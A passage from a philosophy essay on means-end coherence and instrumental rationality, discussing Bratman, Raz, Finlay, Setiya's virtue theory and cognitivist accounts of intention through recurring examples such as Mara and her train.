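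Bratman therefore added a justification that applies on each occasion. To govern herself, a person must have a definite position on the practical question in front of her. If Mara intends to catch the train but does not intend what she thinks catching it requires, she has no clear position. Coherence is part of self-governance, not just a habit that promotes it. Bratman also holds that we have an intrinsic reason to govern ourselves, so Mara has a reason to be coherent tonight, however well she runs the rest of her life.

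Bratman's argument handles single lapses better than Korsgaard's second argument does, but it depends on our having a reason to govern ourselves. Millgram asks where that reason comes from. If it comes from self-governance being one of our ends, then Bratman is telling us to be coherent as a means to that end, and critics who deny that ends give reasons for means will not accept this. If it comes from the value of self-governance, Bratman needs an argument that self-governance is valuable, and Millgram thinks he only asserts that it is.

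Millgram also doubts that self-governance is a common end. The popularity of romance novels and thrillers suggests that many people long to be swept away by uncontrollable passions or urgent events. Others have children, or take jobs that subject them to an employer's whims. At one point Bratman restricts his discussion to people who care about governing themselves. But a battalion commander who lets his superiors direct him also goes wrong if he fails to plan coherently, and Millgram thinks the explanation should be the same for him as for everyone else.

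The appeal to value seems more promising because it does not assume that ends give reasons. But a reason to govern oneself could be weak or outweighed by other reasons, whereas Mara's fault looks strict. Way's proposal has the same limitation. He points out that intending an end without intending the means wastes psychological resources, because the agent keeps monitoring her progress towards something she won't achieve. That waste is real, but it is small if Mara falls asleep five minutes later.

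Millgram prefers to read Bratman as saying that a planning agent must be coherent to have any view about what to do. Bratman resists such arguments because he allows that something can be an agent without being a *planning* agent. If some agents act without making plans, Bratman's norms do not apply to them, and agency by itself does not require the coherence that planning requires.

### A norm about actual means

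Jeremy Fix, in *The Instrumental Rule*, understands the norm as requiring people to take means that actually work, rather than to intend the means they believe necessary. A driver who wants to reach Memphis and stays on the wrong highway has coherent attitudes, but he violates Fix's norm because he is not taking a means to his end.

This has some merit. If willing an end is setting oneself to cause it, as Korsgaard says, then the driver has failed at what he set himself to do. Fix's norm also leaves plenty of room for error, since people often take means that don't work.

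But it doesn't seem to explain what is odd about Mara. Suppose she doesn't set the alarm, a barking dog happens to wake her at six, and she gets up and catches the train. What she did doesn't violate a norm about actual means, but she was just as incoherent the night before. The driver, by contrast, may be perfectly rational. So even if Fix has identified a genuine standard for action, means-end coherence still needs a separate explanation.

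### Raz's denial of a distinct norm

Raz thinks we do not need a special norm here. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* and a reply to critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), he accepts that reasons extend from ends to means. If I have an undefeated reason to do something, I have a reason to follow any one of the plans that would facilitate it. But this reason comes from whatever makes the end worth pursuing. Adopting the end gives me no reason to realise it or to take the means.

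Raz agrees that people often go wrong when they do not take the means to their ends, but he thinks they are misusing a general capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, examines the two examples Raz relies on, weakness of will and chronic dithering. Both can stop people from taking the means to their ends, and both can stop them from adopting ends they believe they should adopt. Since the failure is the same whether it affects means or ends, Raz concludes that no form of rationality deals specifically with means and ends.

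Sobel thinks this conclusion is too dramatic. If the same mistake turns up in more places than we expected, we can broaden our idea of instrumental rationality to include failures to follow one's own advice about which ends to adopt. These "executive" failures would still differ from failures to find out what is valuable. He also questions the examples, because a ditherer may already have the end of not wasting time, which her failure to adopt other ends would thwart.

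Raz's account explains Mara's failure if she thinks the journey is worth making, because she then fails to act on a reason she recognises. It has more trouble with the book-burner, who sees no reason to burn the books and so isn't ignoring any reason he recognises when he doesn't fetch the matches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a woman knows she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss. Instead, she forms an intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is a necessary means to the killing. She has gone against her own judgment, yet she still seems to have satisfied some requirement. If she has, the requirement cannot just be to respond to reasons as she sees them.

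Raz is more persuasive about delay. He imagines having the goal of giving up smoking after several failed attempts. He believes that the only way is to stop altogether, but he is still smoking and working up the nerve to adopt this plan. He has the end and does not yet intend the necessary means, but he is not irrational. The usual definition of incoherence allows this as long as he does not believe that he must form the intention *now*. But if he were still working up the nerve twenty years later, we might doubt that giving up was really his goal.

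### Whether someone who refuses the means has the end

Finlay generalises this doubt into scepticism about the norm. On his view, someone who refuses to take the means she knows to be necessary does not really have the end. In that case, nobody ever violates the instrumental norm, so there is no such norm.

In *Against All Reason*, Finlay sets two conditions for a genuine command of reason. People must be able to violate it, and it must be evidently reasonable to expect them to comply. The second condition rules out a strict norm about desires or values. Someone might value world peace but believe that only slaughtering half the world's population would achieve it. It would be unreasonable to demand that she either pursue the slaughter or stop valuing peace.

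The norm must therefore concern willing, which is hard to define. By elimination, willing is a lasting state that a decision produces and that can lead to action when the time comes. It cannot be the act of deciding, because that is over in a moment and the norm is supposed to apply afterwards too. Nor can it be the effort of pursuing an end, since someone who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow makes no such effort tonight. If willing an end includes being ready to take the known means, it is fair to ask how anyone could will the end and refuse those means.

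We can test this by adding details to Mara's evening. In one version, she hasn't packed, she has invited a neighbour to breakfast at eight, and when she remembers the alarm she shrugs and goes on reading. Finlay seems right that this Mara does not intend to catch the train, whatever she says about it.

In another version, she has packed her bag, paid for a ticket and told her sister when to meet her. She remembers the alarm and knows she has to decide about it now, but the novel is good and she reads until she falls asleep. Finlay could say that her intention lapsed while she was reading, or that she briefly lost sight of the need for the alarm. Either is possible, but the only sign of it here is the failure itself. She has not changed her plans and is still counting on being on the train. An intention usually guides many of a person's actions, so it can keep guiding most of them while failing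 to produce one necessary step.

The second version of the story supports the majority view that such failures are possible. It also shows why Finlay's view is tempting, because if we took away the packing, the ticket and the message to her sister, we would have less and less reason to say that Mara intended to travel. An agent can fail to take the means to an end she really has, but probably only if she is generally disposed to take them.

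So it is possible to violate means-end coherence, and the accounts based on intention may yet explain what is wrong with doing so. But even if one of them succeeds, it will not prove the desire-satisfaction norm. Korsgaard says explicitly that willing an end, not desiring it, gives us a reason to take the means, and commitments and plans are also more than desires. Mara, standing in front of the wall, has not committed herself to anything, so these arguments give her no reason to count the tiles. If she decided to count them, coherence would require her to intend whatever she thought she had to intend in order to finish. On the wide-scope reading, she could satisfy that requirement just as well by changing her mind and walking on.

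## Setiya's argument that agency is too thin to supply standards

Korsgaard and Bratman both put a good deal into their accounts of the will, such as a law one gives oneself or a concern with governing oneself. Setiya thinks that being an agent involves much less than this, and too little to yield any standard of practical reason. He makes the case in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007). As Silverstein presents it, the argument goes roughly like this:

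1. Suppose Fs are a kind of G, and being a good F is not just a matter of being an F and being a good G. Then something in the distinctive nature of Fs must explain the difference.
2. Dispositions of practical thought are a kind of character trait.
3. Nothing in the nature of practical thought or of action could explain why these dispositions should have a standard of their own.
4. So a good disposition of practical thought is just a disposition of practical thought that is good as a trait of character.

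A disposition of practical thought is a tendency to give certain considerations a certain weight when deciding what to do, such as always putting one's own interests first.

Setiya illustrates step 1 with parents, who are a kind of person. Someone can be a good parent without being a good person, as a gangster might be if he is patient and loving with his daughters. The explanation must lie in what it is to be a parent, and the special relation parents have to their children provides it. People born on a Tuesday are also a kind of person, but nothing about being born on a Tuesday could set a standard, so a good person born on a Tuesday is just a good person who happens to have been born that day. In this respect, Setiya thinks, dispositions of practical thought are more like people born on a Tuesday than like parents.

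Silverstein finds the principle in step 1 far from obvious, but he doesn't contest it, because most rationalists already believe that something distinctive about practical reasoning gives it its own standards. Smith's comparison of agents with toasters relies on a similar idea. Smith and Setiya can agree that the nature of a kind may set a standard for its members, but disagree about whether the nature of an agent does.

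Setiya's conclusion is a virtue theory of practical reason. To find out whether putting one's own interests first is a good way to think about what to do, we have to ask whether people of good character think that way. In Marshall's interview *What Anscombe Intended & Other Puzzles*, Setiya applies this to the question "Why be good?" We can sensibly ask whether justice and benevolence are virtues, as Callicles does in Plato's *Gorgias*. But someone who grants that they are, and still asks why she should act as a good person would, is using "should" for some standard other than good character, and if ethical rationalism is false, no such standard exists.

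On Setiya's view, the desire-satisfaction norm is likewise true only if a person of good character would always give some weight to the fact that an action serves one of her desires. (He treats means-end coherence separately, as a requirement on the beliefs that intentions involve.) The whole argument therefore depends on step 3, which he supports with a theory of action.

### A theory of action without approval

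Elizabeth Anscombe noted in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. If you are surprised to learn that you are talking out loud as you type, you are not talking intentionally. Setiya works with a simpler claim, which he calls Belief. Whenever someone acts intentionally, there is something that she is intentionally doing, and not merely trying to do, in the belief that she is doing it. A golfer attempting a long putt believes that she is hitting the ball, even if she does not believe that she is sinking the putt.

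Setiya takes Belief to be a necessary truth, so a theory of action has to explain it. He argues that the guise of the good does not explain it. Mara could think that counting the tiles would be pleasant without counting them or believing that she was. Seeing merit in an action is different from believing that one is performing it, so seeing merit can't explain why that belief always accompanies intentional action.

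Setiya himself proposes that to take a consideration as one's reason for doing something is to have a "desire-like belief" that one is doing it because of that consideration. Suppose I go for a walk because the weather is fine. On his account, a single mental state represents me as walking for that reason, as a belief would, and moves me to walk, as a desire would. Setiya then needs no further explanation of why anyone who acts for a reason has a belief about what she is doing, since the state includes that belief. The state concerns only what explains my walking, not what justifies it.

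This would show that we can explain Belief without the guise of the good, but not that the guise of the good is false. A philosopher could accept Setiya's explanation and add that agents always see some good in what they do. In *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin doubts that the thesis was ever meant to explain how people know what they are doing. If she is right, its failure to do so does not count against it.

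Brad Majors, reviewing Setiya's book, questions Belief itself. Chimpanzees and children who cannot yet talk seem to have beliefs and desires that cause what they do, and on a standard view this is enough for them to act intentionally. But they may be unable to form thoughts about their own actions. If Majors is right, Setiya loses his complaint against rival theories, because there is no necessary truth for them to explain. This wouldn't help ethical rationalism much, however. An infant who acts without any thought about what she is doing presumably acts without judging it to be good, so agency would be even thinner than Setiya supposes.

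In his later essays, Setiya no longer requires an agent to fully believe that she is doing what she intends. According to Lillehammer's review of *Practical Knowledge*, Setiya's 2017 collection, she need only have some confidence that she is doing it, or that she is doing other things by which she does it. When her confidence counts as knowledge, it does so because she knows how to do the thing. Someone who dives into the sea and swims to the shore knows what he is doing in this sense, even if he couldn't describe the abilities that keep him afloat. The weaker requirement allows for agents who are confused or deceived about much of what they are doing, but it still doesn't require them to judge that their actions have merit.

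### People who act on what they see as worthless

Setiya also describes people who seem to see nothing good in what they are doing. One man, who is giving up smoking at midnight, decides to smoke a whole pack this evening because he won't be able to tomorrow. He knows that this does nothing to justify smoking it and that he won't enjoy the cigarettes. Another has run out of his burning house in his underwear. When someone points out that his family is still inside, he agrees that under the circumstances the danger is no reason at all for him to flee, but it is still the reason for which he is fleeing. In a third case, which Setiya borrows from Gary Watson, a man acts on his sexual desire even though he believes that it is the work of the devil and gives him no reason to act.

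None of these people needs to be acting under compulsion. The smoker knows he could flush the cigarettes down the toilet. Pleasure doesn't always supply the missing good either, since the smoker expects none and Watson's man thinks that enjoying the devil's work would only make things worse.

A defender of the guise of the good can try to redescribe the cases by saying that "good" includes much more than moral good. Anscombe allowed that Satan could make evil his good if he saw in it the liberty of an unsubmissive will. Velleman complained that this makes for a "rather sappy Satan", one who still loves the good and merely looks for it in unusual places. Raz, in *The Guise of the Bad*, distinguishes doing something because one believes it is bad from being moved, without any relevant false belief, by the features that make it bad. He defends the guise of the good and tries to explain why such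 actions only appear to be inconsistent with it.

The smoker is harder to redescribe, because he claims no unusual good. Perhaps he has inconsistent beliefs and at some level thinks that smoking the pack is worthwhile. But as Kirwin points out, people with ordinary inconsistent beliefs will affirm each of them if asked, whereas the smoker sincerely denies this one. Perhaps only part of him sees some good in it, but then *he* still doesn't, just as one blue part doesn't make a ship blue. Or smoking the pack may appear good to him in the way that the lines in an optical illusion appear unequal to someone who knows they are equal, but many defenders of the thesis meant more than that. If "seeing as good" means only being moved to act, the thesis is true but trivial.

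Setiya doesn't expect the cases to convert anyone, since a determined opponent can always reinterpret them. In *Sympathy for the Devil* (2010), he therefore argues from the meaning of the question "Why are you doing that?" To answer it, I need only say that I am doing it because of some fact. This answer explains my action, and explaining an action does not imply that it is justified. We can say that a man fled because his house was on fire without suggesting that he was right to flee. Setiya holds that the same is true when the man says it about himself.

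Kirwin replies that a claim about what people do can fail to carry over to the first person. People believe some things that are false, but it doesn't follow that I can believe something while acknowledging that it is false. The reply matters because many philosophers think action is related to goodness as belief is to truth. A review of *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, the volume in which Setiya's paper appeared, reports that several contributors describe the good as the "formal end" of practical reason, just as truth is the formal end of theoretical reason.

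Wallace's contrast between belief and choice counts against the analogy, but it doesn't establish all that Setiya needs, because someone who knowingly chooses what he ought not to do may still think something speaks for it. A counterexample to the guise of the good would be someone who could truthfully say "Nothing whatever speaks for this, and I'm going to do it", which sounds much stranger than "I ought not to do this, but I'm going to." Some people, such as the smoker, do seem able to say it truthfully, so such statements are probably possible, though their strangeness still needs explaining.

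Kirwin agrees with Setiya that people like the smoker and the man fleeing the burning house act intentionally and see no good in what they do, but she thinks their actions are defective as intentional actions. When the man outside the burning house says that the fire is no reason to flee, we want to ask again, "Then why *are* you fleeing?" He can only repeat himself. He talks about his flight almost as an onlooker would, and so is alienated from it. On this view, the guise of the good describes intentional action at its best, and the smoker and the fleeing man fall short.

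This version of the thesis is more plausible than the usual one because it allows for the cases. It might also provide a standard that agents can fail to meet, which constitutivists need. But the standard would be to do only what one sees some good in doing, which is not an instrumental norm. Mara sees nothing good in counting the tiles, so by this standard she does better to walk on, whatever she wants.

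Setiya could also object that these best cases may be best cases only of human action. According to the abstract of *Sympathy for the Devil* (2010), human beings may act under the guise of the good, but this is not true of rational agents as such. Some claims about a kind hold in general but permit exceptions. Human beings could therefore tend by nature to look for some good in what they do, while other rational agents had no such tendency. In that case, even a true account of normal human action would not supply a standard for everything that can act for reasons.

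### Korsgaard's identities and the Humean's desires

The guise of the good is central to Setiya's argument because several forms of rationalism depend on it. On the simplest forms, practical thought just is thought about what is best to do or how to live well. Korsgaard's theory in *The Sources of Normativity* is more complicated. She holds that people act from practical identities, such as being someone's friend. These are descriptions of themselves under which they find their lives worth living and their actions worth undertaking. She hopes to derive standards for practical thought from the need for such identities.

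Setiya objects that Korsgaard's theory builds approval into acting for a reason, so that nobody could act for a reason without embracing some way of life as worthwhile. But the smoker may have a reason for smoking a last, joyless pack and find nothing worthwhile in being a person who smokes it. If an agent need not value herself under any description in order to act, Korsgaard's derivation lacks its first premise. She could answer, as Kirwin might, that the smoker is not fully an agent when he smokes the pack. She would then have to show that he has reason to be one, and she couldn't derive that from the mere fact that he acts.

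The Humean view does not depend on the guise of the good, so the cases of worthless action are not counterexamples to it. Mara can want to count the tiles without thinking that counting them is good. According to the publisher's summary of Setiya's book, rationalists who don't assume the guise of the good rely on "dubious views about intention and motivation", and his argument against the Humean depends on rejecting the Humean theory of motivation.

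On Setiya's theory of action, a person who acts for a reason is moved by a desire-like belief that she is acting because of some consideration. That consideration may be a fact about something other than her desires, such as that the house is on fire or that the weather is fine. The belief that moves her is also not a final desire that she already had and needed a means to satisfy. If people can act without such a desire, the Humean derivation of the desire-satisfaction norm starts from a false premise.

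A Humean will probably answer that the man flees because he wants to live, and that a desire-like state is close enough to a desire anyway. The first point may be true of this man without being true of all action. The second doesn't help, because on Setiya's theory the desire-like state is a person's decision to do what she is doing. If that state counted as a desire, every intentional action would serve a desire simply because someone had decided on it, and the norm would give people a reason to do whatever they did. The same bootstrapping problem arose with the ruler who intends to kill his rival. Counting the state as a desire also doesn't help when Mara is in front of the wall, because she has decided nothing.

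Humean psychology has able defenders, including Sinhababu, and Setiya may be wrong about it. If so, his conclusion about the desire-satisfaction norm would still hold, because the derivation would still have to get from description to evaluation. But he would have to give up the sweeping claim in step 3, since the nature of action would then include something that a rationalist like Smith could try to build on.

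### What a virtuous person does about her desires

On the virtue theory, desires may often give people reasons, even if we reject the derivation. A person of good character takes account of her own wishes when she orders dinner or plans a holiday, and of her friends' wishes when she buys them presents. On this theory, desires give reasons only when, and because, giving them weight is part of being a good person.

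On the virtue theory, a ruler who wants to stay in power has no reason to kill his rival if a good person in his position would give that desire no weight. The desire-satisfaction norm has no such limit, so it gives him some reason to do it.

Whether Mara has a reason to count the tiles depends on how a good person treats an idle whim. If she is waiting at the station with ten minutes to spare, perhaps a good person would indulge it, and then her desire gives her a slight reason to count. If her sister has just fallen down the stairs, a good person would probably ignore the whim, and then it may give her no reason. Anyone who disagreed about either case would have to argue about good character, and facts about agency would not help. Setiya admits that he has no detailed account of the virtues, so he has not shown that Schroeder is wrong to find a tiny reason even here.

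The virtue theory lacks one attraction of constitutivism, the hope of answering a sceptic by pointing to something she is already committed to. Lillehammer explains that good practical thinking, as Setiya conceives it, is not available to everyone, because it requires certain capacities and a proper upbringing. A person can therefore have reasons that nothing in her present motivation would lead her to recognise. Setiya told Marshall that his own ethical beliefs can be justified if they are true, but that he cannot show those who disagree that they are mistaken without appealing to standards they reject.

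### Silverstein's objections

Jay Wallace, praising the book, remarked that if we accept Setiya's minimal conception of practical thought, good practical thought can probably only be a good trait of character. Silverstein doubts that we should accept that conception, for two reasons.

On Setiya's account, when I take the fine weather as my reason for walking, I believe that I am already walking. But people also take things as reasons beforehand, while deciding what to do. Setiya could say that his theory is about what happens when someone acts and was never meant to cover deliberation. Silverstein replies that the rationalists whom Setiya wants to refute are interested in deliberation. Even if action requires no approval, deliberation might, and then practical reasoning could have internal standards that a theory of what accompanies action would never reveal.

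The objection exposes a gap, part of which Silverstein later filled in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*. He argues that people can go on deliberating after they have settled what they have most reason to do. The smoker may be certain that he has most reason to throw the pack away and still be wondering whether to smoke it. Since he has already answered the question about reasons, he must be trying to answer a different one. If so, people don't always deliberate to find a justification, just as they don't always assume they have one when they act.

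Silverstein thinks the other question depends on what practical reasoning aims at. For Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure and pain alone determine what we do, it would be which action is most pleasant. For an instrumentalist, it would be which action best satisfies the agent's desires. If deliberation necessarily aims at something, it is not as thin as Setiya needs it to be. He can deny that it has any such aim, or object to each candidate in turn, as he does to Velleman's. His theory of the desire-like belief supports neither reply, because it starts only after deliberation.

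Silverstein's other objection is that calling an intention a "desire-like belief" doesn't explain how it motivates action. Beliefs don't normally bring about what they represent. Someone may notice, halfway through a packet of biscuits, that she is eating because she is bored. Like the walker, she has a belief about what she is doing and why, but hers doesn't make her eat. Setiya answers that the walker's belief makes him walk because it is an intention, and intentions are a distinctive sort of psychological state. Silverstein replies that this labels the difference without explaining it. The guise of the good at least offers an explanation, since many philosophers think that judgements about what is good or justified motivate people because of their content.

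This objection seems less damaging than the one about deliberation. The smoker judges that he should throw the pack away and isn't moved to do it, so the power of such judgements to move people also needs explaining. And every theory of action has to leave something unexplained. Humeans rarely say why desires move people; they define a desire as a state that does. Setiya could treat intention in the same way, though his theory would still leave open a question that another theory might answer. Velleman tries to answer it by adding a drive to understand oneself, and such a drive could give action an aim.

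In the later paper, Silverstein also asks how agency is related to criticism. We blame the man outside the burning house for acting on a *bad* reason, which makes sense only if he can respond to reasons as good or bad. On Setiya's account, this ability is distinct from the ability to act for a reason. Yet every creature we know of that can act for reasons is also open to criticism for acting on bad ones. Setiya partly explains this by saying that people can't stop themselves from acting on bad reasons unless they know what their reasons are. This shows why someone who can respond to criticism must be an agent, but not why every agent should be able to respond to criticism.

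Silverstein admits that he can't prove the two abilities inseparable. He just finds it hard to imagine someone who deliberates and acts but whom it would be a mistake to criticise. But the evidence that the abilities go together comes from human beings, and something particular to humans might explain why they do. Setiya's view allows for this, since he holds that people may act under the guise of the good, while rational agents as such need not.

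### Whether Setiya has changed his view

Setiya (2014) returned to the question through Bratman's theory, arguing in *Intention, Plans, and Ethical Rationalism* that anyone who explains means-end coherence by the nature of planning is led to a comprehensive ethical rationalism. According to a review of *Rational and Social Agency*, the collection in which the paper appeared, Setiya reasons that Bratman can explain why people should be coherent on every occasion only if incoherence is a failure *as an agent*. But then all of practical rationality must be a matter of being good as an agent. Someone can make and carry out plans without caring about other people's needs, so her indifference would not be irrational. Moral reasons would then not apply to everyone, which Setiya finds unacceptable.

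The reviewer thinks Bratman can escape the objection because practical rationality may have more than one source. Coherence could come from the nature of planning, and moral reasons from facts about virtue. This matters here because agency could then ground an instrumental norm without grounding the rest of practical reason. Setiya's argument in the paper relies on the intuition that when we call people practically irrational, we are assessing them as agents. That intuition is strong if "irrational" means inconsistent or ineffective, but much weaker if the word covers every failure to respond to a reason. The reviewer grants that if there were two sources, we would still have to work out how to combine their demands into a single verdict about what to do.

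Setiya is more generous to constitutivism in his 2017 collection than in his 2007 book, where he wrote that there is "nothing in the nature of action" from which the standards of practical reason could derive. In Lillehammer's account of the collection, Setiya does not deny that a valid argument leads from the nature of agency to some basic norms, but he does deny that it leads to any *ethical* conclusions. Birds and bees may have to behave in certain ways in their natural surroundings to succeed as the kind of things they are, but rational agents as such have no natural surroundings, and they succeed just by doing whatever they set themselves to do.

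This may be more a change of emphasis than of doctrine, since Setiya, in *Practical Knowledge*, still identifies the standards of practical reason with those of ethical virtue. The concession is also small, because the standard it grants is not means-end coherence. If Mara sets herself to catch the train and doesn't catch it, she fails by this standard, whether she neglected to set the alarm or the railway cancelled the train. The standard doesn't apply to the tiles, because she has not set herself to count them. A poisoner who kills his victim fully meets it, though he had no reason to kill anyone.

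## Explaining means-end coherence by the beliefs in intention

If agency supplies no standards of practical reason, Setiya needs another explanation of Mara's mistake about the train. Good character doesn't seem to explain it, because a wicked person who neglects the means to her end makes the same mistake as a good one. Setiya answers that the mistake lies in Mara's beliefs. Beliefs must meet their own standards, whatever we conclude about action, and her intention to catch the train may involve a belief that doesn't fit with her others.

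This is cognitivism about instrumental reason, which explains means-end coherence by requirements on the beliefs that intentions involve. Gilbert Harman, Velleman and Wallace have also defended versions of it, and Bratman is its leading critic. *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* sets out a much bolder view, that all practical reasoning is a kind of reasoning about what to believe and every practical norm is a norm of belief. Mara's case does not require a view that general.

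A simpler case shows the appeal of the idea. Suppose Mara intends to be on the 7 a.m. train tomorrow and also to have breakfast at home with her neighbour at eight, although she knows she can't do both. Intending both is irrational, though wanting both is not. If intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, we can explain the difference, because when she intends both, her beliefs about tomorrow morning can't all be true.

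### From intending the end to believing that one intends the means

The explanation of means-end coherence takes a few more steps. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, sets it out in roughly this way:

1. Mara intends to catch the train.
2. Whoever intends to do something believes that she will do it.
3. So Mara believes that she will catch the train.
4. She also believes that she will catch it only if she now intends to set an alarm.
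5. Rationality requires that [if one believes P, and believes that if P then Q, then one believes Q].
6. So rationality requires Mara to believe that she intends to set an alarm, unless she gives up one of the beliefs in steps 3 and 4.

Step 2 is the strong premise about intention and belief, and step 5 is a requirement called closure. Like the wide-scope version of means-end coherence, closure forbids a combination of attitudes without specifying which one to give up. If Mara stops believing that she will catch the train, by step 2 she no longer intends to catch it. If she stops believing that she must intend to set an alarm, the conflict also disappears. Either change would make her means-end coherent, so closure gives the right result in both cases.

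But suppose she keeps both beliefs. Means-end coherence then requires her to *intend* to set the alarm, whereas closure requires only that she *believe* she intends to. That belief could be false. Perhaps last night she decided to set an alarm for a trip she then postponed, and she now misremembers making that decision tonight. Her beliefs satisfy closure, but she doesn't intend to set the alarm.

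Bratman doubts that we are infallible about our own intentions. If he is right, one cannot close the gap by claiming that believing one intends something guarantees that one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his example, in which you planned to go shopping on Friday, then decided to go on Thursday instead, but have temporarily forgotten the change. You believe that you intend to go on Friday, but you actually intend to go on Thursday.

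In *Cognitivism about Instrumental Reason* (2007), Setiya allows that people can have false beliefs about their own intentions, but argues that in this context such a belief is a failure of theoretical rationality, the kind that governs belief. His explanation therefore uses two requirements, closure and not being mistaken about what one intends. If Mara wrongly believes that she intends to set the alarm, she violates the second requirement. If she corrects that belief and changes nothing else, she violates closure. She can satisfy both only by intending to set the alarm, by giving up her belief that she will catch the train, or by giving up her belief about what catching it requires. These are also the three ways she can become means-end coherent.

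The proposal fits well with the practical knowledge that Anscombe described, since being wrong about one's own intention seems different from being wrong about the railway timetable. But Bratman and Brunero argue that it leaves the explanation incomplete. A false belief is not usually incoherent, and people often hold false beliefs on good evidence. Mara may vividly remember deciding and have no reason to distrust that memory. A cognitivist has to explain why she is still irrational without appealing to a requirement to intend the means, since that is the norm in question.

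Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, raised an objection to Wallace that also applies here. Beliefs about our intentions are supposed to represent the intentions we have, so normally we decide first and the belief follows. If Mara formed an intention only to make her belief about it true, the belief would have come first, with no intention to represent. She needs some other ground for deciding to set the alarm, and that ground would provide most of the explanation of the norm. Setiya could reply that his requirements rule out a combination of attitudes and do not tell Mara in what order to change them. That seems fair, but it shows only that deciding removes the conflict in her beliefs, not that this conflict was what was wrong with her.

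A cognitivist could instead concede that people who are wrong about what they intend are not irrational. Brunero suggests that this may be the best option, because false beliefs already excuse people in similar cases. The driver who is wrong about the highway to Memphis is coherent, and so is the doctoral student who puts off deciding about her paperwork, even if her trust in herself turns out to be misplaced. If a false belief about her future intentions excuses her, perhaps one about her present intentions does too. This seems right about Mara when she misremembers. She would decide at once if somebody told her she hadn't decided, so she lacks a piece of information.

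### Intending what one doubts one will do

Bratman also rejects the strong premise itself. He describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to go on "autopilot" while riding, so he has no belief either way about whether he will stop. Brunero adds the example of a man who intends to lift a heavy log that has fallen onto his porch but has no view about whether he will manage it.

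If Mara has slept through several alarms this month, she too may intend to catch the train without believing that she will. She would still go wrong if she believed that she had to decide now to set an alarm and did not decide. But the derivation would not explain why, because step 3 would be false.

In another counterexample, you have forgotten a change of plan, so you intend to go shopping on Thursday but do not believe that you will go then. John Broome responded by restricting the premise to people who believe that they intend to do something. Bratman objects that means-end coherence applies to all our intentions, including any that we don't believe we have, so the restricted premise cannot explain the whole requirement. The restriction also doesn't help with the cyclist, who knows what he intends.

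Harman suggested that in such cases people intend only to *try*. The man with the log would intend to try to lift it, and he presumably believes that he will try. Brunero replies that this saves the premise but not the explanation. Suppose the man believes that he will lift the log only if he intends to bend his knees, and he does not intend to bend them. He is clearly incoherent. But he may remember trying last time with his legs straight, and failing, and so not think that bending his knees is necessary for trying. If he intends only to try, he has not neglected any means he thinks necessary, and we can no longer explain his incoherence. Similarly, the cyclist may think that he must intend to turn left at the right moment in order to reach the bookshop, but not in order to try to reach it.

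Harman and Velleman also suggest that "intend" is ambiguous. It can describe a plan, whose outcome the agent regards as settled, or a goal, which she pursues without regarding success as settled. The strong premise would then be true only of plans. Brunero replies that means-end coherence applies to goals too, since the man is just as incoherent if lifting the log is merely his goal.

Brunero's answer seems right if the man is certain that he can't lift the log with straight legs, because he then has no alternative. It may need a qualification for other cases, since I may coherently keep the goal of arriving on time while refusing to steal my neighbour's car if I still have a small chance of making it by bicycle.

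One of Velleman's arguments for the strong premise is that it sounds paradoxical to say "I am going to do it, but I don't believe that I will." Brunero replies that "I am going to do it" is not always the natural way to express an intention. A golfer facing a difficult putt would more naturally say that she is going to try to sink it, and she can add without paradox that she doesn't believe she will succeed.

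Velleman also imagines that he intends to fly to Chicago next Tuesday but knows he often forgets trips he has planned. He asks why he should have to buy a ticket if he is agnostic about whether he will go. Brunero replies that he doesn't have to, because the wide-scope requirement allows him to give up the trip. That may be sensible if the ticket is expensive and he is likely to waste it. The requirement still applies to him, since giving up the trip is one way of meeting it.

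Velleman also argues that people coordinate their behaviour by assuming that intentions will succeed, which would be odd if the person with the intention were agnostic about whether it would succeed. People sometimes do assume this, but a basketball player who sees her teammate preparing to shoot may move into position for a rebound, taking account of his intention without assuming that the ball will go in.

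Finally, Velleman asks why our intentions must be consistent if we are agnostic about whether we will carry them out. Brunero describes a farmer who grows five kinds of fruit and brings four of them, chosen at random, to market each day. A shopper who knows this can reasonably believe of each fruit that she will probably be able to buy it, but she would be irrational to intend to buy all five. Intentions must therefore be consistent even when they involve only a belief that success is likely. The example also creates a difficulty for cognitivists, because the shopper's mistake is in her intentions, not in her beliefs about what she will probably buy.

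### Beliefs about what is possible

Wallace can allow for the cyclist because he assumes less about intention. His medium premise is that intending to do something involves believing that it is possible. Suppose Mara intends to catch the train but does not intend to set an alarm. She then believes that it is possible to catch the train and, if she is minimally self-aware, that she does not intend to set an alarm. If she also believes that catching the train is possible only if she intends to set one, her beliefs are inconsistent.

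In his 2005 paper, Brunero objects that "possible" can mean two things here. In a broad sense, something is possible if it is an option for us, as passing a test is but immediately ending global warming is not. Mara does believe that catching the train is possible in this sense. But catching it can be possible even if she doesn't yet intend to set an alarm, since she could still decide to set one.

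In a narrow sense, something is possible only if it can happen given the agent's other intentions. In this sense, whether she can catch the train does depend on her intending to set the alarm. But then Wallace's premise about intention is false. People sometimes notice that they are being incoherent, and they then intend an end while believing that their other intentions rule it out. Wallace could say that a *rational* person intends only what she believes to be possible in the narrow sense. That may be true, but it assumes the norm he wants to explain.

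Brunero's later paper raises a related problem about logic. You can consistently believe that Hank could go to Nashville, that he couldn't go there without going to Tennessee, and that he isn't going to Tennessee. In the same way, Mara can believe that she could catch the train, that she couldn't catch it without intending to set an alarm, and that she doesn't intend to set one. She thinks the combination of catching the train and not intending to set an alarm is impossible, but it doesn't follow that catching the train is impossible.

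Robert Binkley's weak premise (1965) is that whoever intends to do something does not believe she *won't* do it. Suppose Mara intends to catch a train, but believes that she does not intend to set an alarm and that she won't catch the train unless she intends to set one. Closure requires her to conclude that she won't catch it or to revise one of those beliefs. If she draws the conclusion, then by Binkley's premise she no longer intends to catch the train. Brunero prefers an even weaker premise, that whoever intends to do something is not *certain* she will fail. He thinks this premise gives cognitivists their best explanation.

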